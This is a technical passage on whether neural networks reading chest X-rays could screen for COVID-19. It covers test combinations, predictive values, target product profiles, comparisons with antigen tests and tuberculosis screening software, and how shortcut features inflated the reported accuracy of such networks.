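In the first weeks of the Italian epidemic, Luigi Sacco Hospital in Milan routinely took chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19 and kept CT for selected cases. Staff took the X-rays with a portable machine inside the isolation wards. Flor and colleagues analysed 680 patients who arrived between 21 February and 31 March 2020 and had both an X-ray and a swab. PCR was positive in 547 of them (80%).

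A radiologist with more than 20 years' experience reread the X-rays for the study, knowing the symptoms but not the PCR results. Of the 458 X-rays the radiologist called positive, 432 (94%) came from infected patients, as did 115 (52%) of the 222 called negative. With so many of the patients infected, a positive X-ray was a good reason to move a patient to a COVID-19 ward before the PCR result arrived, but a negative one did not justify sending the patient elsewhere. If only 20% of the patients had been infected, about half of the positive X-rays would have been false positives at the same sensitivity and specificity.

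Two trainees who read the same images and agreed on a verdict had nearly the same sensitivity as the expert, 75% against 79%, but a specificity of only 58% against about 80%. This favours the neural networks, because software that matched the expert could have spared a hospital many false alarms on a night when only trainees were on duty.

The X-rays also picked up infections that the first swab had missed. Twelve patients had a positive X-ray and a negative PCR, then a positive PCR an average of 3.2 days later. Another 25 had X-rays typical of COVID-19 but never had a positive swab. After reviewing their other results, including antibody tests and some CT scans, the researchers judged seven highly likely to have had COVID-19, 17 probable cases and one a false positive. These judgements are not fully independent of the X-rays, which were part of the reason for suspecting COVID-19. Doctors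 would also have leaned towards COVID-19 in doubtful cases because four in five patients were infected.

The review *Covid-19 imaging* advises CT for emergency admissions, such as patients who have had a stroke or need urgent surgery, when rapid PCR results are unavailable. The scan can reveal unsuspected lung disease, but a clear scan does not make it safe for staff to stop wearing protective equipment.

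### Combining the two tests

A health service can combine X-ray and PCR in series or in parallel. In series, a person counts as infected only if both tests are positive, as when staff swab only people with a positive X-ray. In parallel, one positive result is enough, as when doctors isolate anyone who tests positive on either.

Write *s* for the sensitivity of the X-ray and *t* for that of PCR. Of all infected people, a share *s* have a positive X-ray. If PCR detects the same share *t* of these as of other infected people, the share positive on both tests is *st*. The share negative on both is (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*), and parallel testing catches everyone else. The same reasoning applies to uninfected people, with *F* and *G* for the shares whom the X-ray and PCR wrongly flag:

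- Series: sensitivity = *st*, specificity = 1 − *FG*
- Parallel: sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*), specificity = (1 − *F*)(1 − *G*)

These formulas assume that the two tests are independent among infected people and also among uninfected people. Within either group, the X-ray result does not help predict the PCR result.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients with symptoms are infected. The X-ray has a sensitivity and specificity of 73%, as in the Cochrane review. PCR has a sensitivity of 80%, as estimated for three days after symptoms begin, and an assumed specificity of 99%.

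| Testing | Sensitivity | Specificity | Infections found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray alone | 73% | 73% | 146 | 216 |
| PCR alone | 80% | 99% | 160 | 8 |
| Both, in series | 58% | 99.7% | 117 | 2 |
| Both, in parallel | 95% | 72% | 189 | 222 |

Parallel testing finds 29 more infections than PCR alone but also isolates 214 more people who do not have the virus. Series testing needs far fewer swabs but misses 43 more infections.

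PCR and X-ray results are unlikely to be exactly independent. If both tests tend to miss the same mild cases, the share of infected people positive on both is *st* + *c* for some positive *c*. This raises the sensitivity of series testing by *c* and lowers that of parallel testing by the same amount. But PCR does best early in the illness and X-rays later, which might make *c* negative and parallel testing more sensitive than the formula predicts.

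The evidence on this is thin. In the Cochrane review, CT was abnormal in about 76% of the 177 patients whose first PCR had missed the infection, compared with 87% of infected patients generally. This suggests a small positive *c*, but the interval includes zero. In Milan, all twelve infected patients with an initially negative swab had a positive X-ray, when nine or ten would be expected if the two tests were independent. But doctors there ordered more swabs when the X-ray and PCR disagreed, so infected patients with a clear X-ray and a negative first swab were less likely to be retested and counted.

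The same assumption lets us estimate what an X-ray adds after a negative PCR. If doctors consider a patient 60% likely to be infected, a negative swab lowers that probability to 23%, using the PCR figures above. A positive X-ray then raises it to 45%, and a clear one lowers it to 10%. Neither X-ray result confirms or rules out infection, but 45% is high enough to justify keeping the patient isolated and taking another swab, which is in effect what WHO advises.

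### Rationing PCR by X-ray

Now suppose that the laboratory cannot test all 1,000 patients. If they all have an X-ray, it flags 146 of the 200 infected and 216 of the 800 uninfected, about 360 people. Giving the available PCR tests to this group would cover 146 infected patients, while giving 360 tests at random would cover 72. Selecting patients by X-ray therefore doubles the number of infected people tested, although it leaves 54 untested. Because PCR misses a fifth of infections, it would detect about 117 with X-ray selection and 58 with random testing.

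For *N* people with prevalence *p*, X-ray triage reaches *Nps* infected people and uses *N*[*ps* + (1 − *p*)*F*] tests. The same number of tests given at random would reach a share *p* of infected people among those tested. Subtracting one from the other gives

extra infected people reached = *Np*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *F*)

Triage therefore beats random allocation only if the sensitivity *s* exceeds the false-positive rate *F*. In the example, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.46, or about 74 people, and triage requires 1,000 X-rays.

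This condition can fail. When the two Israeli radiologists in Kerpel and colleagues' study counted any opacity as positive, one flagged 87% of infected patients and 75% of uninfected ones, which is a small gain. The other flagged 69% and 73%, so rationing by that radiologist's readings would have been slightly worse than choosing patients at random.

A neural network has one real advantage for this job. It gives each patient a score, so a hospital could choose how many people to test instead of accepting the number a radiologist flags. A hospital with 200 tests could give them to the 200 patients with the highest scores, and one with 500 could go further down the list.

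Random allocation is a weak comparison, though, because a doctor can already choose whom to test without an X-ray, by fever, loss of smell or contact with a known case, and the network would have to improve on that choice. The 54 untested people would also tend to be at an earlier stage of the illness, when they are more likely to infect others. In Milan, X-rays missed 29% of infections in patients whose symptoms had begun within the past five days, compared with 16% in those ill for longer.

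In people without symptoms, using X-rays to choose who gets PCR finds barely more infected people than choosing at random. As the previous section showed, if a share *v* of infected people have a trace of the disease on their X-rays, sensitivity *s* cannot exceed *v* + (1 − *v*)*F*, so *s* − *F* cannot exceed *v*(1 − *F*). Suppose 50 of 1,000 contacts are infected, 2% of infected people have a trace, as in Singapore, and the network wrongly flags 10% of the uninfected. It would select about 100 people for PCR, of whom at most six would be infected, compared with about five if 100 were picked at random. If 10% of infected people had a trace, X-raying all 1,000 contacts would still find at most about four more infected people than random selection.

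CT does better by this measure, but still misses too many infections for a screening programme. With the 18% sensitivity and 98% specificity in WHO's second edition, CT would select 28 of the same 1,000 contacts for testing, nine of them infected. Selecting 28 at random would include only one or two infected people. But CT would also leave 41 of the 50 infected people untested.

### Pooled PCR

Laboratories had another way to stretch scarce tests, which was to mix samples from several people and run one PCR on the mixture. If the pool is negative, everyone in it counts as negative. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each person separately. With *k* people per pool and infections scattered independently among them, the expected number of tests per person is

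1/*k* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The first term is each person's share of the pooled test. The rest is the chance that at least one person in the pool is infected, in which case everyone in it needs a separate test. This calculation assumes the pooled test is always correct.

| Prevalence | People per pool | Tests needed for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 196 |
| 5% | 5 | 426 |
| 20% | 3 | 821 |

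Pooling saves the most tests when few people are infected, which is usually the case when screening people without symptoms. X-ray triage achieves least in that setting. Pooling would cover all 1,000 contacts with 426 tests, including the infected people with clear lungs. Among the 1,000 patients with symptoms, X-ray triage would reach more of the infected, 146 compared with 88 for pooling, because 360 tests in pools of three would cover only about 440 people.

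Mixing samples dilutes each one, so a pooled test can miss someone who carries little virus. If a pool tests positive, its members must wait for a second round of tests. Pooling saves reagents but not swabs, and Ecuador had run short of both. It doesn't help a place like the Galápagos before April 2020, when the nearest laboratory was on the mainland. A hospital there with an X-ray machine could at least have used it to decide where to put a breathless patient while the swab was on its way to the laboratory.

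## How sensitive and specific a screening test must be

A hospital that X-rays breathless patients while waiting for PCR results can tolerate many wrong readings, because these patients are already quite likely to be infected and PCR will usually correct a mistake. A health service that X-rays people who feel well, and isolates everyone with a positive result, has neither advantage, so it needs a far more specific test. How much more specific depends on how common the infection is and how much harm each kind of error does.

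### Targets for COVID-19 tests

Health bodies set sensitivity and specificity targets in target product profiles, which list for manufacturers the minimum and desired properties of a test for a stated use. The profile closest to the X-ray proposal, in WHO's *Target product profiles for priority diagnostics*, is for places where PCR is unavailable or too slow to be useful, as in premise 1. It covers people with symptoms that suggest COVID-19 and close contacts of confirmed patients, with or without symptoms.

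The United Kingdom published two profiles of its own. The UK government's *Target Product Profile* (2020) for point-of-care tests, issued that June, covers quick tests that help staff triage patients. MHRA's *Target Product Profile* (2020), from the country's medicines and devices regulator, covers laboratory tests for national testing programmes, and the figures below come from its November 2021 revision.

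| Profile | Intended use | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Desired sensitivity and specificity | Slowest acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, point of care | Suspected cases and contacts where PCR is missing or too slow | 80% and 97% | 90% and above 97% | 40 minutes |
| UK, point of care | Triage of people with symptoms (minimum), or with or without them (desired) | 80% and 95% | 97% and 99% | 2 hours |
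| MHRA, laboratory | Finding current infection in people with or without symptoms | 80% and 97% | 99% and 99% | 5 hours |

*COVID-19 Point-of-Care Diagnostics That Satisfy Global Target Product Profiles* (Ghaffari, Meurant and Ardakani, 2021) compares the WHO and UK point-of-care profiles and gives WHO's desired specificity as 99%. The figure in WHO's database is lower.

Under all three profiles, a test may miss up to one infection in five (80% sensitivity) but may wrongly flag at most one uninfected person in 20 (95% specificity). The MHRA allows 80% sensitivity for tests that are faster, handle more samples or detect several viruses at once, but expects standard PCR to reach 99%. The UK government called its own minimum an initial estimate based on expert opinion and said that a test falling short of the profile might still have a role.

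The profiles are written for tests on samples such as swabs or saliva, not for X-rays. Their accuracy figures are still a fair standard for X-rays, because a person who isolates after a false positive loses the same number of days whichever test produced it.

Radiologists reading X-rays of suspected patients fall short of WHO's minimum for both sensitivity and specificity, at 73.1% and 73.3% in the Cochrane review. The networks would meet it with the 96% sensitivity and 97% specificity that Poly and colleagues pooled from early X-ray studies. If those figures are reliable, there is good reason to take the proposal seriously.

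For contacts without symptoms, however, the ceiling described earlier limits sensitivity, whatever the papers report. A network with WHO's minimum specificity can reach 80% sensitivity only if the infection leaves a trace on the X-rays of at least 79% of infected people. Radiologists reading CT scans flagged about 56% of infected people without symptoms, and X-rays show less than CT scans do.

### The chance that a positive result is right

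Bayes' rule gives the predictive value of a positive result from the test's accuracy and the prevalence:

P(infected | positive) = P(positive | infected) × P(infected) / P(positive)

The vertical bar means "given". As before, *p* is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *F* the share of uninfected people whom the test flags. Positive results come from two groups. Infected people with a positive result make up a share *ps* of everyone tested, and uninfected people with a positive result make up a share (1 − *p*)*F*. Adding the two gives P(positive), so

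positive predictive value = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

Suppose a town tests 10,000 people, 2% of whom are infected. That makes 200 infected people and 9,800 uninfected ones.

| Result | X-ray, at Cochrane's accuracy | A test at WHO's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive | 146 | 160 |
| Infected, negative | 54 | 40 |
| Uninfected, positive | 2,617 | 294 |
| Uninfected, negative | 7,183 | 9,506 |
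| Positive results that are right | 5% | 35% |

The two tests find nearly the same number of infections, but the X-ray produces nine times as many false positives. Its negative results are right 99.3% of the time, compared with 98% for telling all 10,000 people they were uninfected without X-raying anyone.

In the hospital studies behind the Cochrane figures, 62% of the patients were infected. At that prevalence, the same X-ray would give 4,532 true positives and 1,015 false positives per 10,000 patients, so about 82% of its positive results would be correct. A doctor in such a hospital could reasonably come to trust a positive X-ray, but that trust would be badly misplaced when screening mostly healthy people, because a much larger share of the positives would be false.

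Bayes' rule is easier to work out mentally with odds. The odds of infection after a positive result equal the odds before the test multiplied by *s*/*F*, the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is about 2.7 for the X-ray and about 27 for the WHO-minimum test. At 2% prevalence, the odds before the test are 1 to 49, and a positive X-ray raises them only to about 1 to 18.

This calculation may underestimate the specificity of X-ray screening, because many of the uninfected patients in hospital studies had other lung or heart disease. Healthy people would have fewer opacities that a reader could mistake for COVID-19. Research on tuberculosis software shows how large this effect can be. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025) covered a whole mass-screening population and found a specificity of 83.6% even at the lowest threshold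 with laboratory data. Three earlier studies of the same product found specificities from under 50% to 62% at thresholds giving 90% sensitivity, but they counted only people with valid laboratory results, which meant people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray.

But sensitivity also falls when the people tested are healthier. The UK government warned of this even for tests that detect the virus itself. Cochrane's CT figures for people without symptoms, 55.7% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity, would give 111 true positives and 872 false positives in the town, so 11% of the positives would be correct. If X-rays showed signs of disease in only 2% of infected people, as in Singapore, at most 2.4% of the positives from a network with 90% specificity would be correct.

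### The specificity needed for a given predictive value

The formula also works backwards. If a health service wants at least a share *q* of its positive results to be right, then *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*F*] must be at least *q*. Rearranging gives the largest false-positive rate it can accept:

*F* ≤ *ps*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *p*)]

With a prevalence of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%, at least half the positive results are correct only if the false-positive rate *F* is at most 0.016/0.98, or 1.63%. The specificity must therefore be at least 98.4%, which is already above WHO's minimum. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with sensitivity kept at 80%.

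| Prevalence | Half of positives right | 80% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 91.1% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| 62% | Any specificity | 67.4% | 85.5% |

Higher sensitivity does little to increase the share of positive results that are correct. At 2% prevalence, even a test that caught every infection would need a specificity of 98.0% for half its positives to be correct. When infection is rare, nearly everyone tested is uninfected, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than there are infections to detect. A developer who wants to screen the healthy public should therefore work mainly on specificity.

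The share of positive results that must be right, *q*, need not be half. Some services would isolate ten people to stop one infected person from visiting a care home, and others would not. Choosing *q* therefore means deciding how much a needless isolation matters compared with a missed infection.

### Weighing missed infections against needless isolation

Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to make this choice explicit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Let *w* be the harm of isolating one uninfected person, as a fraction of the benefit of finding one infected person. If a service thinks missing an infection is as bad as isolating ten people for nothing, then *w* is 1/10. For *N* people tested,

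net benefit = (true positives − *w* × false positives) / *N*

Isolating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Isolating everybody finds all the infections but counts every uninfected person as a false positive. A test is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both policies, since neither requires a test. The next table shows the net benefit for the town of 10,000 at 2% prevalence, multiplied by 10,000 so that the unit is one infection found.

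| Needless isolations judged as bad as one missed infection | Isolate nobody | X-ray | WHO-minimum test | Isolate everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −115 | 131 | −780 |
| 50 | 0 | 94 | 154 | 4 |
| 200 | 0 | 133 | 159 | 151 |

If a missed infection counts as much as ten needless isolations, X-ray screening does more harm than doing nothing. It becomes better than doing nothing once a missed infection counts for more than 18 needless isolations, because it produces 18 false positives for every true positive. Above about 133, isolating everybody is better than X-raying them. Between 18 and 133, X-ray screening is the best choice for a town with no other test. A care home in which one infection could kill several residents might well fall in that range. A whole town is less likely to, because most of the people isolated would lose work or schooling to prevent a fairly small number of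 infections.

Even this result overstates the X-ray's benefit, because it uses the sensitivity found in people who were ill. Net benefit also gives every detected infection equal value, although finding someone on the tenth day of symptoms prevents far fewer infections than finding them on the first, and X-rays are most sensitive late in the illness. The calculation also omits the burdens of the X-ray itself, including staff time and a small dose of radiation for each of the 10,000 people.

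The same reasoning sets a network's operating threshold. Lowering it catches a further share Δ*s* of infected people and flags a further share Δ*F* of uninfected ones. The change is worth making if

*p* × Δ*s* > *w*(1 − *p*) × Δ*F*

The table compares three thresholds at which a hospital could run a hypothetical network, with *w* set to 1/10. Its last two columns give net benefit per 10,000 people.

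| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | At 2% prevalence | At 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 60% | −202 | 1,580 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 62 | 1,520 |
| High | 50% | 99% | 90 | 992 |

At 20% prevalence, which is realistic for patients with symptoms during a wave, the low threshold is best. At 2%, the low threshold is worse than having no test, and the high threshold is best, although it misses half the infections. The network and its AUROC are the same in both columns. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, a common default that takes no account of prevalence or the consequences of a positive result. If a paper reports only one sensitivity and one specificity at such a threshold, a health service cannot tell how the network would perform at the threshold the service needs.

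### Antigen tests as the rival

The town in these examples has only an X-ray machine. From late 2020, many towns could also have had antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins in a swab and give a result within about half an hour without a laboratory. These tests address the objection in premise 1 that PCR is slow and scarce, so X-ray screening must be compared with them as well as with PCR.

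Dinnes, Sharma and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of these tests in another Cochrane review, *Rapid, point-of-care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection*. Average sensitivity was 73.0% in people with symptoms and 54.7% in people without, and specificity was 99.1% and 99.7%, respectively. The table compares these results with Cochrane's imaging figures, applying both to 10,000 people at 2% prevalence. For people without symptoms, it uses CT figures instead of X-ray figures because the direct X-ray evidence for this group comes from only four infected people.

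| People and test | True positives | False positives | Positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, antigen test | 146 | 88 | 62% |
| Symptoms, X-ray | 146 | 2,617 | 5% |
| No symptoms, antigen test | 109 | 29 | 79% |
| No symptoms, CT | 111 | 872 | 11% |

Antigen tests and imaging miss about the same share of infections. They differ almost entirely in false positives, and imaging produces about 30 times as many in both groups.

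Antigen tests also had weaknesses. Their average sensitivity met WHO's 80% minimum only in the first week of symptoms, when it was 80.9% (Dinnes et al.). They missed more infections when the sample held little virus, but these misses matter less because people with little virus in the nose tend to be less infectious. X-rays, by contrast, tend to miss early infections.

In 2020 there was some case for using X-rays instead of antigen tests, which came late and could run out, because an X-ray machine uses up almost nothing. On data available in November 2020, Ghaffari and colleagues listed five rapid tests for the virus as satisfying the profiles, and only two were antigen tests. The case is much weaker for later papers. By 2022 WHO's imaging guide counted antigen tests alongside PCR, but Azeem and colleagues were still comparing the X-ray with PCR in July 2023.

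### Tuberculosis software

Health services use neural networks on a large scale to screen healthy people for tuberculosis by chest X-ray. Since 2021, WHO has advised that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over. The recommendation, which WHO (2025) retains, is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. If the software flags someone, they give a sample of sputum (phlegm coughed up from the lungs) for a molecular test. Like PCR for COVID-19, this test detects the germ's genetic material.

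Accuracy targets for tuberculosis screening allow lower specificity than those for COVID-19. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* (2026) gives the older WHO target as at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In August 2025 WHO replaced that target with *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025), which apply to any screening technology and set separate figures for three kinds of test.

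| Kind of test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Optimal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A single accurate screening test | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| A sensitive test combined with another screening test | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
| A highly specific test for places that other tools cannot reach | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |

WHO used a model to set these figures. It required that the whole process, including the laboratory test, find at least 60% of people with tuberculosis, and that about 5% of those referred to the laboratory have the disease. The minimum figures are meant to meet these requirements where 1% of people have tuberculosis, and the optimal figures where 0.25% do. The exception is the highly specific test, which at its minimum accuracy lets the process find only 50% of cases. WHO accepted this for a cheap test that could reach people who would otherwise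 not be tested. At a prevalence of 0.1%, no test in the model could meet the requirements.

The 5% figure is approximate. By Bayes' rule, a single test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a positive predictive value of 4.3% at 1% prevalence. WHO accepts that about 19 in 20 positive results on a tuberculosis screen will be wrong. That rate would be far too high for COVID-19 screening if every positive result sent someone into isolation.

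Manufacturers have to show that their products meet WHO's standards. In 2024 WHO invited them to submit TB detection software for independent assessment, and six products passed, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of WHO's announcement. The approval does not cover children under 15. WHO's draft specification for such products (2024) requires that the software be able to replace the human reader, and leaves it to separate studies to determine whether patients benefit.

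Between July 2025 and March 2026, a programme in Delhi X-rayed 168,568 people aged 15 and over at camps in the city's slums, as The Pioneer reported in *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). AI software flagged 18,377 of them (10.9%). Of those flagged, 16,866 completed a molecular test, which confirmed tuberculosis in 877 (5.2%), almost exactly the share in WHO's model.

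Because so few of the people screened had tuberculosis, these numbers imply a specificity of about 90%, well above the 73% for X-rays in patients with suspected COVID-19. This supports the defenders of the COVID-19 proposal on one point, that a network can read large numbers of X-rays from mostly healthy people without flagging a quarter of them. The software's sensitivity is unknown because the programme offered molecular tests only to people the software had flagged, which left missed cases uncounted.

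Specificity also varies from place to place. Scars from an old infection can resemble active disease, and Scott (2025) notes that X-rays have low specificity where HIV and past tuberculosis are common. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, therefore say each programme should set its own threshold according to local prevalence and laboratory capacity. WHO recommends that programmes choose a target sensitivity and then adjust the threshold using data from their own population.

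*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a programme in Manila that made such adjustments while it was running. Staff began with a threshold of 25 on the software's scale because it referred 35% of people for testing, the same share as the programme's radiologists had referred. Within two weeks referrals rose to 37.5%, and staff raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the software was referring 32.6% of people, and 4.9% of everyone screened had confirmed tuberculosis. After staff raised the threshold to 32, referrals fell below 25% and the share of people screened who had confirmed tuberculosis fell to 4.2%.

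For every 1,000 people screened, the last change therefore saved at least 76 laboratory tests and came with about seven fewer confirmed cases. If the two periods were otherwise alike, the programme missed one more case for roughly every ten needless tests it avoided. That corresponds to a *w* of about 1/10, although the staff were responding to the limits of their laboratory and probably did not think of the change as trading cases for tests. The people screened in the two periods may also have differed, in which case some of the drop in confirmed cases reflects fewer infections rather than missed ones.

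### Why 18 false alarms per case can be acceptable for tuberculosis

In Delhi there were about 18 negative molecular tests for every confirmed case, and the X-ray in the COVID-19 example also raised about 18 false alarms for every infection it found. WHO may therefore seem inconsistent in recommending X-ray screening for one disease and advising against it for the other.

In Delhi, a false alarm for tuberculosis meant giving a sputum sample and waiting for the result, whereas a false alarm for COVID-19 without PCR means isolation, and no later test will show that it was needless. Tuberculosis also lasts so much longer than COVID-19 that finding a case still does a lot of good even if confirmation takes a week.

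If the town does have PCR, it could use it to confirm each positive X-ray, as a tuberculosis programme would. This would take 2,763 PCR tests and reach 146 of the 200 infected people. Pooled PCR would do better, because about 2,740 tests would cover all 10,000 people, including the 54 infected people whom the X-ray missed. This estimate uses the formula given earlier, with eight people per pool. Pooling would need 10,000 swabs and lose some sensitivity through dilution, but it would need no X-rays.

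A tuberculosis programme cannot skip the X-ray as easily as a COVID-19 programme can. Many healthy people cannot cough up sputum for testing, as WHO notes, whereas anyone can give a nose swab. Asking about symptoms first is cheap but misses too many cases, because about half of the people with confirmed tuberculosis in community surveys report no symptoms. *Bridging the analog divide* (2026) puts the share who report no cough at over 60%. An X-ray can identify some of these people.

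This advantage may shrink. In the second edition of its diagnosis guideline, WHO now recommends tongue swabs for people who cannot produce sputum, molecular tests that can be run near the patient, and pooled sputum testing where resources are extremely short. If those tests become cheap and sensitive enough to use on everybody, tuberculosis programmes may also no longer need the X-ray.

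## Why high reported accuracies did not carry over to hospitals

Premise 4, that neural networks can read the images accurately, depends on figures like the 96% sensitivity and 97% specificity that Poly and colleagues pooled from early studies. Most developers obtained such figures by training a network on part of a public image collection and testing it on the rest.

### What the tests of ConXNet and COVID-Net measured

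Azeem and colleagues developed ConXNet using a public collection of 3,616 X-rays labelled COVID-19 and 10,192 labelled normal, from the data-science website Kaggle. They took 3,500 of each, trained the network on 70% of these 7,000 images and tested it on the other 2,100. It classified 97.8% of the test images correctly and got about 46 wrong.

On 2,100 images, chance could move that figure by only about 0.6 percentage points either way, so ConXNet can sort images from this collection into its two groups. The test doesn't show which image features the network used, or whether it would work on images from hospitals outside the collection. Since every negative image was labelled normal, the network never had to distinguish COVID-19 from another lung disease. Azeem and colleagues also report a precision (positive predictive value) of 97.9%, but half of their images were positive. If 2% of the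 people screened had COVID-19, fewer than half of the positive results would be correct at the same error rates.

Azeem and colleagues also describe a "real-world evaluation", but they drew its images from the same test set. They list four further sources of test images, with 2,473, 183, 559 and 400 images. These add up to 3,615, one fewer than the number of COVID-19 images in the Kaggle collection, so the four sources probably supplied that collection's COVID-19 images and are not a new test. Azeem and colleagues report no separate results for these sources and do not say where the normal images came from.

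COVID-Net was an earlier and better-known network. Its developers assembled their own public collection, COVIDx. Azeem and colleagues give its accuracy as 90%, 92.4% and 93.3% in different parts of their paper. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports evidence that several hospitals installed COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

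In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained their own network on 29,986 images from a later version of COVIDx to test how well this training prepares a network for hospital images. The network's AUROC was a perfect 1.00 on 400 other COVIDx images. It was only 0.60 on images from the University of Wisconsin's hospitals, 0.61 on a Spanish collection and 0.57 on a large collection from many institutions, where guessing would give 0.5. The study tested the COVIDx images rather than COVID-Net's design, but it means that a high score on COVIDx is almost no evidence that a network can detect COVID-19 in a hospital.

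### How a shortcut arises

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being a sign of disease. Suppose that hospital A supplies all the COVID-19 images and hospital B supplies all the others. Radiographers put a metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right, and the two hospitals use different styles of letter. A model could then use the letter style to identify the COVID-19 images without detecting any sign of disease.

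1. The program adjusts each weight against the slope of the loss. For a weight in the network's last layer, the slope for one image is *g* = (*p* − *y*)*x*, where *p* is the score, *y* the label and *x* the strength of the feature to which the weight applies.
2. The letter looks the same in every image from a hospital and predicts the label perfectly. Lung opacities vary in place and density, and some infected patients have none. The weights for the letter therefore tend to grow fastest.
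3. Once the letter alone brings *p* close to *y*, the factor (*p* − *y*) is close to zero for every image. The weights almost stop changing, including those that might have come to respond to opacities.
4. The test images come from the same two hospitals and show the same two letters, so the network scores almost perfectly.
5. At hospital C, infected and uninfected patients have the same letter. It no longer separates them, and the AUROC falls towards 0.5. Only what the network has learned about lungs keeps it higher.

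A network can score well by recognising which hospital an image came from, even if each hospital supplied both positive and negative images. If hospital A supplied 90% of the positive images and 10% of the negative ones, and hospital B supplied the rest, a network that labelled every image from A positive and every image from B negative would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. In Allen School (2021), a University of Washington news article, the computer scientist Joseph Janizek uses the term "worst-case confounding" for complete separation, where all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another. He explains that a network can then recognise the datasets without learning anything about the disease.

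Age can cause the same problem. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers on COVID-19 networks in detail. In 16 of them, the comparison group included pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A network trained on these images may only be telling children from adults.

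Machines and positioning differ too. Staff usually X-ray standing patients from back to front and patients too ill to stand from front to back, often with a portable machine. A score based on this direction adds nothing, because the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows that the patient cannot stand. The direction may be a genuine clue within one hospital during a wave, when very ill patients are more likely to have COVID-19, but the score will mislead wherever staff use portable machines for other patients.

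Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the images. A network could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and classify images as COVID-19 or not, with an AUROC of 0.68.

### The experiment by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee looked for shortcuts in the kind of network that others had reported as accurate (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Developers had mostly published instructions rather than trained networks (DeGrave, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Physics World), so the team rebuilt a typical network from such instructions and trained it on two datasets.

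| Dataset | COVID-19 images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408 X-rays of 262 patients, from figures in publications and websites | 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at one US hospital |
| II | 1,596 X-rays of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals around Valencia in Spain | 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I copied the usual practice. Dataset II was meant to be better, because both groups came from one region and one research team had published both. The researchers kept all of a patient's X-rays either in training or in testing, then tested each network on unseen images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

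| Training images | Unseen images, same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

When tested on the other dataset's images, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Dataset II was no safer, because its COVID-19 images came from more hospitals and a later period than its other images, and 58.1% of them were front-to-back views, compared with 4.7% of the others.

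Two simpler models showed the same gap, so the fall does not seem to be due to very complex networks being especially prone to shortcuts. The gap also remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted as positive only the Valencia X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They did this because the Valencia patients might have been harder to diagnose. Publications favour striking cases, whereas the Valencia patients counted as infected on a laboratory test even if their lungs looked clear.

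They then used three methods to find out which features the networks relied on. The first was the saliency map, which gives every pixel a number for its effect on the score. For pixel *i* of an image *x*, the number is

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

where *f* is the network's output and *x*′ a comparison image from an uninfected patient. The average runs over many comparison images and over values of α from 0 to 1, which gradually turn the comparison image into *x*. A pixel gets a large number if it differs from the comparison images and the output is sensitive to it. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that someone had drawn on images for publication, the image corners, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

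For the second method, the researchers trained another pair of networks to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those of infected patients, and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as they should, but they also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The original networks usually misclassified the altered images.

The third method was to edit images by hand. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the uninfected patient's score rose from about one in a million to about one in two. The infected patient's score fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so that image contained other features that the network associated with COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None of these swaps changed the infected patient's score as much as swapping the markers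 did, and only about four changed the uninfected patient's score as much. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in COVID-19 images, also raised the score, but only to just under 1%.

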